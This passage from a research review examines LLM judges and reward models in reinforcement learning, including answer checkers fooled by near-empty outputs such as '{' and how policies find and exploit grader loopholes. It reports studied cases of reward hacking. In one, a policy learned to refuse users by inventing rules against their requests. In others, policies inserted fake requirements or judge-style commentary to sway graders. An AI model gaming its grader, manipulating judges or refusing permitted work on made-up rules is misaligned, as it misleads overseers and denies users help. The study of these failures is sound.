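The Qwen team credits the program with part of the fix, but its other two measures work by leaving fewer decisions to the judge. The judge's instructions now distinguish content that can vary, such as timestamps, from content with only one correct form, which the prediction must match exactly, so praise inserted there earns nothing. The team also removes everything except the prediction before the judge reads it, so the judge never sees self-praise in the policy's reasoning. Both changes move part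 of the reward up the table's ordering. Given the arithmetic above, they may well have helped more than the anchor.

A judge also shaped this model before reinforcement learning began. For the imitation stage, the team sampled three answers to each of 10,250 prompts from another model, had a judge pick the best, and discarded the prompt if even that answer scored too low, which left 7,094 examples. Choosing the best of three is mild optimisation compared with thousands of training steps, but it makes whatever the judge favours slightly more common in the data. Kimi K2's developers similarly filtered simulated tool-use sessions with a judge that applied rubrics.

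### The dispute over the word "verifiable"

Because so many pipelines described as verifiable contain language-model judges, researchers disagree about what to call this kind of training. Gunjal and colleagues present rubric rewards as an extension of RLVR, and as a middle ground between right-or-wrong checks and preference rankings. They define RLVR as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. They justify this by the form of the reward, since the criteria are written down, each can be judged separately, and developers can apply them to any new response.

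Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) group methods differently, starting from the task, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They write that RLHF and its variant with AI feedback, in which a model supplies the preferences, are still the main methods for tasks where no one can check quality directly. They use the term "LLM-judge" for both scalar reward models and judges that write out their reasoning, and policies learned to exploit both in their experiments.

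Gehrmann's view doesn't match either position. A reward model and an evaluation metric each take in a text and return a score for its quality, so he calls them "two sides of the same coin" and says they are prone to the same spurious correlations. On that view, it hardly matters whether a judge's developers call it a verifier. He still advises against merging the two research fields, citing Goodhart's law. He treats tasks with known answers separately, and says the models that grade them mostly match strings between the correct answer and the generated one.

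Some of this disagreement is about what "verifiable" means. It can describe a question for which a fact settles whether a response is right, whoever grades it (the factual sense), or a grader whose procedure returns a definite verdict (the procedural sense). Multiplying 17 by 24 and comparing the result with 408 is verifiable in both senses, which is probably why no one had to distinguish them while RLVR was limited to arithmetic.

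Much recent work relies on the procedural sense alone:

- Chen and colleagues list verifiability among the defining properties of a rubric, and mean that evaluators can apply each criterion independently and reproducibly.
- *AutoGym* (2026), a system that generates "verifiable" practice environments for agents, grades open-ended tasks with judges. One assesses the outcome, another the method, and a third combines the two into a reward between 0 and 1. A wrong outcome reached by a sound method gets partial credit.
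- Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, use "verifier" for a judge that applies written criteria to an agent's work. They test such verifiers against 2,464 human rulings on investment-banking tasks, so the final authority is a person's opinion of whether the work met the criterion.

The oddest case comes from Liu and colleagues themselves. To train their judges, they had a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, score responses from 0 to 9, and rewarded the smaller judge for coming close:

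reward = 1 − (judge's score − larger model's score)² / 81

If the larger model gave an 8 and the judge a 5, the reward is 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. The paper calls this a verifiable reward. It is verifiable in the sense that anyone can repeat the calculation, but it only measures how closely the judge agrees with the larger model about something neither can check. The paper then describes training a policy on this judge's scores as non-verifiable.

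A definite verdict doesn't protect a reward from being gamed as well as a fact does. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation models to maximise BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text written by a person. According to Gehrmann, the models learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. The scoring used deterministic formulas and fixed references, with no learned grader, but overlap with one good translation doesn't establish whether another translation is good.

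A judge's binary verdicts can also be noisy. Before settling on its rubric, the Qwen team tried two simpler rewards that returned only 0 or 1. In the first, the judge saw the computer's real output and chose whether the current policy's prediction or the initial policy's was closer to it. Training was slow because the judge's choice became unstable whenever both predictions were plausible but worded differently. In the second, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real computer, and training barely progressed. When a prediction was nearly identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for choosing between them. The five-part rubric, which used a graded scale, worked better than either binary reward.

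Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Gehrmann asked several models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the models he tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. Some of that gap is probably error in the labels, since human raters agreed with one another on 73% of cases. Even so, someone who measured only whether the verdict was reproducible would have been much too confident in it.

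On this point Liu and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least for a reward taken as a whole, because a written criterion makes a verdict easier to inspect but doesn't make it true. Gunjal and colleagues are right, though, that a rubric isn't just another preference score, and the title of their paper acknowledges that its domains are not verifiable. Verifiability is better judged one criterion at a time. A careful reader can settle whether a response "states that the patient should not take ibuprofen with warfarin", but whether it "shows empathy" is a matter of opinion. A rubric that contains both kinds of criteria is partly verifiable, and the verifiable share varies from prompt to prompt.

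The label "verifiable" seems most justified for the reference-based judge, which is given a correct answer to compare with the response. If Gehrmann is right that this job is mostly string matching, a language model should be able to do it about as reliably as a program while allowing for differences in wording. The remaining weakness is that the judge must also read the response, which the policy writes and could use to influence the grade.

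## Can a grader that holds the correct answer still be fooled?

A language-model judge given the correct answer can still accept a response that contains no answer. Developers adopted such judges even in mathematics because answer-checking programs tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form.

### Correct answers that programs reject

If the answer key has π/4 and the response has 45°, a program that doesn't convert units marks the response wrong. Training then makes the policy less likely to repeat a correct solution.

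*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used grading programs on a strong reasoning model's responses, using GPT-4o's labels as the correct judgments. Those labels closely matched the labels of two people on a sample of 1,000. At most 2% of the answers each program accepted were wrong, but it rejected a much larger share of the correct answers, especially outside mathematics.

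| Program | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

How often a program accepts correct answers depends heavily on its configuration. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, cites an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of a set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers, while the most lenient accepted 95.2% of the same set. Programs can also produce false positives. The audit found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct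 number is 10,000 or more.

To recover the lost answers, Huang and colleagues added a second stage. Whenever the Hugging Face program rejected a response, an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters compared its answer with the reference. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 using the program alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

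### Checkers trained to compare answers

Using a large model to check every response is expensive, so several groups have trained small ones for the job.

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on answers and verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.0. It takes the question, the reference answer and the short final answer extracted from the response, writes out some reasoning, and ends with true or false. In one example, it accepts 4.9 N·m for the work done in pushing a box, where the reference answer is 4.9 J and a program rejected the response. The paper presents the verifier as a robust replacement for rules.

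Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained a family of checkers that give a one-word verdict with no reasoning. They designed the checkers to evaluate models, not to train them. The training set had 43,204 examples, many of them the same answer rewritten in equivalent forms. GPT-4o labelled the original responses twice, and people reviewed the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels differed. Every checker scored above 95% accuracy.

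Huang and colleagues tested both checkers on answers that the Hugging Face program had not accepted. General-Verifier accepted 86% of the correct ones and the 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted 78%, while the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model from their second stage accepted 49%. They then fine-tuned that model into a checker called R1-Distill-Verifier, which accepted 62% of the correct answers. The answers it accepted were also correct more often than before fine-tuning.

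R1-Distill-Verifier failed as a training reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's score for the policy's responses fell steeply. The policy's benchmark accuracy also collapsed, so the evidence of failure does not depend on GPT-4o's judgement alone. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long strings of random characters. This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in preference rewards. On a second mathematics dataset, the best policy trained with this checker scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the program alone.

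In one transcript, having the correct answer seems to have contributed to the checker's error. The reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's answer was "{". The checker described the policy's answer as {0.3}, a set containing the number 0.3, and ruled the two equivalent. It had apparently used the reference answer to complete the policy's. Running a program first didn't prevent the error, because the second stage exists to overrule the program's rejections.

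### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same problem when a training run collapsed. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model almost 50 times the size of Huang's checker, and it was given the reference answer each time. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94% of the trained policy's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the policy's outputs correct.

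Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty responses to questions from five datasets. Some responses were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. Others were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" or the word "Solution" in one of four languages. None answers the question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
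|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (the proposed repair) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A test on ordinary responses would not have revealed the weakness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did on 500 such responses, but it accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often.

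Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined good accuracy with relatively few false positives, but the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. If so, hiding the question should help. Doing so cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions that judges often need to see to tell whether two answers match.

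The wording of the prompt may also explain an apparent contradiction between the two studies. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols only 0.4% of the time, but their standard prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a model and its prompt together, so a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

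To fix this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as an incorrect answer. These sentences typically state only what "we need to find". They added them to 160,000 existing graded responses and fine-tuned two judges, called Master-RMs, on the combined set. The new judges gave almost no false positives, and their agreement with human graders stayed high.

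An earlier judge, trained on the 160,000 responses without the new examples, already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, though its highest was 11.5%. Most of the improvement over general-purpose judges therefore came from training on ordinary verdicts rather than on the new examples. Zhao and colleagues tested the Master-RMs only on fixed responses, as Gupta and Joshi point out, so it is unknown whether a policy could find other ways to fool them.

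The evidence for xVerify is better. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of attack on it, which succeeded an average of 0.4% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter version, compared with 7.7% for General-Verifier and 18.8% for R1-Distill-Verifier. They also trained a policy with xVerify as the second stage. The policy kept improving, and the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.004 of the one based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

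They attribute this partly to xVerify's format, since a checker that writes no reasoning gives an attacker less to manipulate. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose judges in Zhao's main test also answered only yes or no, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. The training data probably matters at least as much.

### Which loopholes a policy finds

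Huang and colleagues found that the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter checker accepted a lone symbol as an answer 24% of the time, but no policy exploited this. They guessed that their policies were too weak to find the loophole.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise account. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it by chance and the judge rewards it when it does. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure:

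exposure = (how often the starting policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

The expected number of times a pattern is rewarded in a training step is the number of responses, times the share that use the pattern, times the rate at which it fools the judge. With 256 responses per step, as in theirs, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.60). A pattern that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

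Lyu and colleagues also fitted a curve for the step at which exploitation begins, with exposure counted in rewards per step:

ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure)

It predicts exploitation at about step 43 for the first pattern and step 119 for the second, give or take a factor of about two. By then the first pattern may well have crowded out the second.

To test the idea, they varied how often a policy produces each trick while keeping the judge the same. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of these with 14 known tricks, including "{", "Thought process:" and bare claims that the answer is correct. They trained three versions of the policy, so that each trick made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4% in the third.

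They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges with hard and easy problems and the three versions of the policy.
- Nine runs used three further judges, on hard problems only.
- Three control runs used a policy with no planted tricks.

A trick counted as exploited once two checks in a row showed a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of test outputs that used the trick, were wrong, and fooled the judge.

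In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

The method also worked when Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In six further runs, they planted only two tricks, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure predicted one trick and either the false-positive rate or the policy's habits predicted the other. Exposure gave the correct prediction in all six runs.

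Four more runs repeated an earlier experiment with one trick blocked by a rule. Exposure correctly predicted which trick would win next in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. When the rule blocked the trick that had won before, another took its place with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. A developer who patches loopholes one at a time gains little from each patch while other loopholes with high exposure remain.

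Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most responses in a group use one trick, another that fools the judge more often can replace it, provided the policy still occasionally produces the second trick. This happened in several of the runs.

### Hard problems and accurate judges

Policies exploited tricks only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, policies did not exploit even tricks with exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step.

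GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same problem, which explains much of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems, so an accepted trick got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the same trick got only 0.7 to 0.8. A trick that fools the judge 60% of the time does worse than the average response to an easy problem, so training discourages it. Without the division by the standard deviation, the ratio between the two advantages would be about the same. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which may account for some of the difference.

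Developers have good reasons to train on hard problems. Ma and colleagues, for instance, removed every question that Gemini 2.0 answered correctly in all eight attempts. But fooling the grader raises a policy's reward most when the policy rarely answers correctly.

Lyu and colleagues also compared R1-Distill-Verifier with the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original model. The policies were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the judge. The fine-tuned checker accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on 13%. Fine-tuning had made the checker worse at rejecting junk, which a test on ordinary answers barely covers.

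### How far the exposure result reaches

All of these runs used one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and 300 training steps. More importantly, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks. Among 174,760 responses from the original policy, only 19 fitted any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded a trick only about once every 36 steps, whereas no trick in the main runs took hold below 1.92 rewards per step. The three control runs showed no exploitation. The study therefore shows which trick takes hold when a policy already produces several fairly often, but not how the policy comes to produce them.

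Other policies have found loopholes on their own. Nobody planted "{" or "Thought Process:" in the Huang and Zhao runs that collapsed. Both groups started from base models, which may produce fragments more often than the instruction-tuned model that Lyu and colleagues used. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a case outside mathematics. Its checker compares an agent's actions with a reference list and uses a judge where an exact comparison won't work. During training on search tasks, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which the judge wrongly accepted. A list of known tricks might not have included this one. Adding a check on style stopped it.

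Some judges rarely accepted any of the 14 patterns. The smallest xVerify model accepted each one on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and always rejected the other 12. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released the same year, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but rejected nearly everything else. Newer judges may have fewer loopholes, but a policy needs only one large loophole to exploit a judge.

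### What a reference answer guarantees

A reference answer defines what counts as correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will compare it with what the policy wrote, and the reward depends on that comparison. Gehrmann describes the judge's task as mostly string matching. That fits what developers want from the judge better than what some judges do, since a string matcher would never complete "{" into {0.3}.

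Grading errors are most dangerous when a policy can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, so the policy could not learn to cause the errors. It still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards, though a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, the grader wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python", which a policy can learn to write, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

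For the same reason, no one can permanently certify a judge as safe. A loophole that is harmless with one policy may do serious damage with another that produces the triggering pattern more often, and a policy's responses change during training. Anyone who claims that a reward is verifiable because the judge has the answer therefore needs to test that judge, with the prompt it will use, on responses from the policy being trained.

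Still, developers can check a grader's decisions against the reference answer, whereas they have no answer key when a preference model overrates a persuasive essay. The exploits found so far in mathematics are crude, and anyone who compares a sample of accepted responses with the key can see that "{" doesn't match 0.3. This advantage shrinks when reference answers are paragraphs rather than numbers, because deciding whether two paragraphs agree requires judgment.

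## Do reward models that reason before scoring resist exploitation?

Many of the tasks people give an assistant have no reference answer, so a judge must assess the response without one. Developers have tried letting the judge reason before it gives a score. Reasoning usually makes judges more accurate on fixed tests, as Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues found in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025). Results are mixed when policies are trained against these judges. Some reasoning judges resisted exploitation longer than judges that score immediately, but policies learned to exploit them too, and in one study the same exploit also fooled much larger models.

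### From a critique to a number

A generative reward model receives the user's request and the response in a template that states the grading rules. It writes a critique, which might say that a cover letter is the right length but never mentions the job. It ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as "Score: 6", and a program extracts the number. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, while a pairwise judge reads two responses and names the better one.

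Whole-number scores can tie, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge's scores tie within a group, separately from how accurate its verdicts are.

Developers can get finer scores by sampling the judge several times and adding the results. If four critiques of the same response end in scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, the response gets 28 out of 40, while another might get 27. Developers can also use the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by the probability the judge gives it. A judge that gives a 60% probability to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 6 has an expected score of 7.2.

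With a pairwise judge, each response can be compared with every other response in its group and rewarded by the share of comparisons it wins. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so this takes a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues, whose 2026 study of judges in training supplies much of the evidence below, found that it made training take about six times as long.

### From generative verifiers to trained reasoners

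The idea dates from two 2024 papers, *Generative Verifiers* and *Generative Reward Models*. Both treated scoring as text generation, and according to Liu, Yu and colleagues, the resulting models outperformed conventional reward models. In 2025, developers began to train judges with the kind of reinforcement learning that had produced reasoning models such as R1.

DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge, writes its own grading principles for each prompt before it writes a critique. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether principles help Google's Gemma 2, the model they built on. Without principles, it picked the better response in 59.1% of a set of difficult chat comparisons. Accuracy rose to 64.0% when it wrote its own principles, and to 68.0% when it was given only principles that had already led GPT-4o to correct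 verdicts. They therefore used GRPO to train the judge to write good principles, with a reward of 1 if its highest score went to the response labelled best and −1 otherwise. They also trained a second reward model to assess the judge's critiques, so that poor ones would count less when several were combined.

Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge on each pair in both orders and gives a consistency reward only if it chooses correctly both times. During training, the judge learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses against it. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that counts a verdict only if it is right in both orders, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0%, compared with 48.6% for the Llama model it started from.

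RM-R1, also from 2025, relied on distillation, which here means imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model.

These methods mostly check the judge's final verdict, but the newest work also looks at the reasoning behind it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques written by people and found that judges often chose the right response for bad reasons. This was rare in mathematics, where invalid reasoning seldom leads to the correct answer. A comparison between two responses has only two verdicts, so even a worthless critique ends in the right one about half the time. Training on verdicts reinforces the critique when that happens. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains the judge on the quality of its reasoning as well as its verdict.

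Adding more rewards doesn't always add more training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) gave their judges a bonus for assessing a pair of responses correctly in both orders, but it had almost no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, which also doubled the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stayed the same. *JudgePanel* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, so that none dominates the others just because its scale is larger.

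### What the judge's training verifies

Whitehouse and colleagues say their method turns judging into a task with verifiable rewards. A program can check whether the judge chose the labelled response, but the reliability of that check depends on the accuracy of the label.

J1 uses two kinds of labels. For 5,000 mathematics prompts, the rejected response has the wrong final answer, so the label is based on a fact about correctness. For 17,000 prompts from real chats, a model altered the user's request, and its answer to the altered version became the rejected response. That response is probably worse in most cases, but no one verified that it was. The judge may also learn mainly to notice answers that miss the point of a request, which is only one way for a response to be bad.

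The formula Liu, Yu and colleagues used to train judges has the same limitation, because it rewards only closeness to a larger model's score. A judge that gives a 5 where the larger model gave a 7 earns (81 − 4)/81, or about 0.95, whether or not the response deserved a 7. If the larger model overrates confident answers, a judge that overrates them by the same amount gets the full reward of 1. The training method comes from RLVR, but it still fits the judge to preferences, as RLHF does with a reward model.

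Reasoning has also sometimes helped judges least in predicting human preferences. One part of the PPE benchmark contains about 10,200 choices that people made between chatbot answers, and another contains about 12,700 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. J1's training raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 65.7% to 72.9% on the pairs with a correct answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the human choices. A conventional scalar reward model from DeepSeek, with 27 billion parameters, scored 68.3% on the human choices, though the comparison is a little unfair to J1, which had no human labels in its training data. The 8-billion-parameter version of J1 gained about four points on both parts. Still, the larger model's results suggest that reasoning helps judges more when there is something to work out than when they must predict which answer people will like.

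### Policies trained against reasoning judges

All of these scores measure judges on a fixed set of responses. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains against the judges. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores.

Judges without reasoning, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO on the formula above. The GRPO stage helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs, such as those that never stopped, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

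Liu and colleagues then used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts that were not in the training set.

Training against judges without reasoning produced the overoptimisation curve familiar from RLHF. Most policies eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 with the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell, even when the 14-billion-parameter judge was given rubrics written by the gold judge.

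The gold scores of policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

The judges' test results had not predicted this. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 fixed examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and, on the scale used here, 100 for perfect agreement.

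| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

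The judge with the highest agreement in the table was one of those that failed. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning trained policies that the gold judge rated highly. The 8-billion-parameter judge that didn't imitate this reasoning failed to do so, even though its agreement was slightly higher.

Liu and colleagues also trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on the gold judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies exploited the low-effort judge most severely, and those trained with the high-effort judge earned the highest gold scores on average. The method requires a lot of computation because the judge reasons about every response the policy writes. The main runs used 32 GPUs for the policy and 32 for the judge, for about 120 hours.

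### What the policies had learned

With the reasoning judges, the training judge's score and the gold score rose together, so there was no overoptimisation by Gao and colleagues' measure. Liu and colleagues then read the responses.

The Llama policy had stopped answering its users. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then added a marker suggesting that the response was over and a note praising the refusal as correct. Finally, it made up a rule banning exactly what the user had asked for and repeated several times that the request broke it. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 responses by hand and found this strategy throughout.

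The gold judge treated the invented rule as genuine. In its written reasoning on the example, it described the essay as disallowed, concluded that refusing was right, and suggested a score of 9. Its instructions already required very low scores for text written to manipulate the judge, and marked where the response began and ended. Liu and colleagues tried several more changes to the instructions, including warnings about this specific pattern, but the judge still missed it.

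The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2% on those and 90.8% on creative writing. This second policy inserted made-up requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the baseline's answer down for ignoring them.

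This is much worse than a policy that pads its answers. A reader would reject the refusals at once, but a developer who watched only the scores would see a small model catching up with the best models of 2025. Checking the policy with a stronger, independent judge, the usual safeguard, would have confirmed the false result. Gehrmann takes the close agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on summaries as a sign that the two models respond to similar features in a text, which may explain why one trick can work on several judges.

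The experiment is limited because a single model, the gold judge, supplied all the labels and also scored the policies. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. If so, a policy that exploited one of those weaknesses in its own judge would have exploited the gold judge too. Another limit is that the other two policies didn't match the Llama policy's Arena-Hard scores.

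The main runs had no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues tested penalties only for Llama with the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policy exploited that judge at every weight they tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. A penalty might work better against the refusal strategy, which took hundreds of steps to emerge and produces responses that look nothing like the original policy's.

### A contrary result in creative writing

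Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they trained policies to write stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave verdicts without reasoning. They trained it to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right for 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its choices, either by answering directly or by reasoning first. The reasoning judges matched it more often at every size.

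The policies were trained with online direct preference optimisation, in which the policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge chooses one, and the update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. In seven of eight combinations of judge size and policy size, the judge without reasoning produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In three of the eight combinations, the difference could have been noise.

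Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run, the reasoning judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold judge's rating, on a separate scale, fell from 803 to 502. Extra training could also make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it matched 79.2% of the gold judge's choices than after further training, when it matched 82.3%.

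These results may be weak evidence about writing quality. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy trained without a reasoning judge opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues showed pairs of stories to another, much larger Qwen3 judge, it preferred the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

In both studies, the judges that did better resembled the gold judge. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasons, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. Judges that didn't reason did better in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold judge doesn't reason either. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that part of the advantage they measured comes from this resemblance rather than better judgment.

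The two sets of results are also more compatible than they look. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, because their gold judge wrote no reasoning to copy. When Liu and colleagues trained judges that way, policies exploited them as well. Together, the studies suggest that reasoning gives little protection when the judge's training rewards only the verdict. Neither study asked people to rate the policies' writing, so neither can show which kind of judge leads to text that readers prefer.

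### Mathematics with the answers withheld

Researchers don't need a gold judge for mathematics, because they can hide the correct answers from the judge used in training and check afterwards whether the policy improved against those answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasoned about each solution before accepting or rejecting it. They sampled the judge eight times per solution and used the share of acceptances as the reward. In the runs without an opposing critic, the policy's accuracy on new problems rose from just under 67% to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the real answers. After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

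The policy had learned to impersonate its judge by adding commentary to its solutions as if the judge, or a critic, had already reviewed them and been persuaded. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed.

Averaging eight samples from the judge didn't prevent this. Averaging reduces random errors, but if a passage misleads the judge in nearly every sample, the average score will be wrong too.

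The judge's reasoning also deteriorated. It wrote about 3,000 words per solution at the start of training but only about 500 by the end, mostly repeating the policy's steps and accepting unsupported claims. The judge's parameters never changed, so the policy's new style of writing must have caused the decline. A judge chosen for its long reasoning may therefore reason less as training goes on. Huang and colleagues' small checker showed a similar weakness when its own reasoning led it to treat "{" as the correct answer.

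Reasoning may still have slowed the exploitation. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited the judge sooner. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

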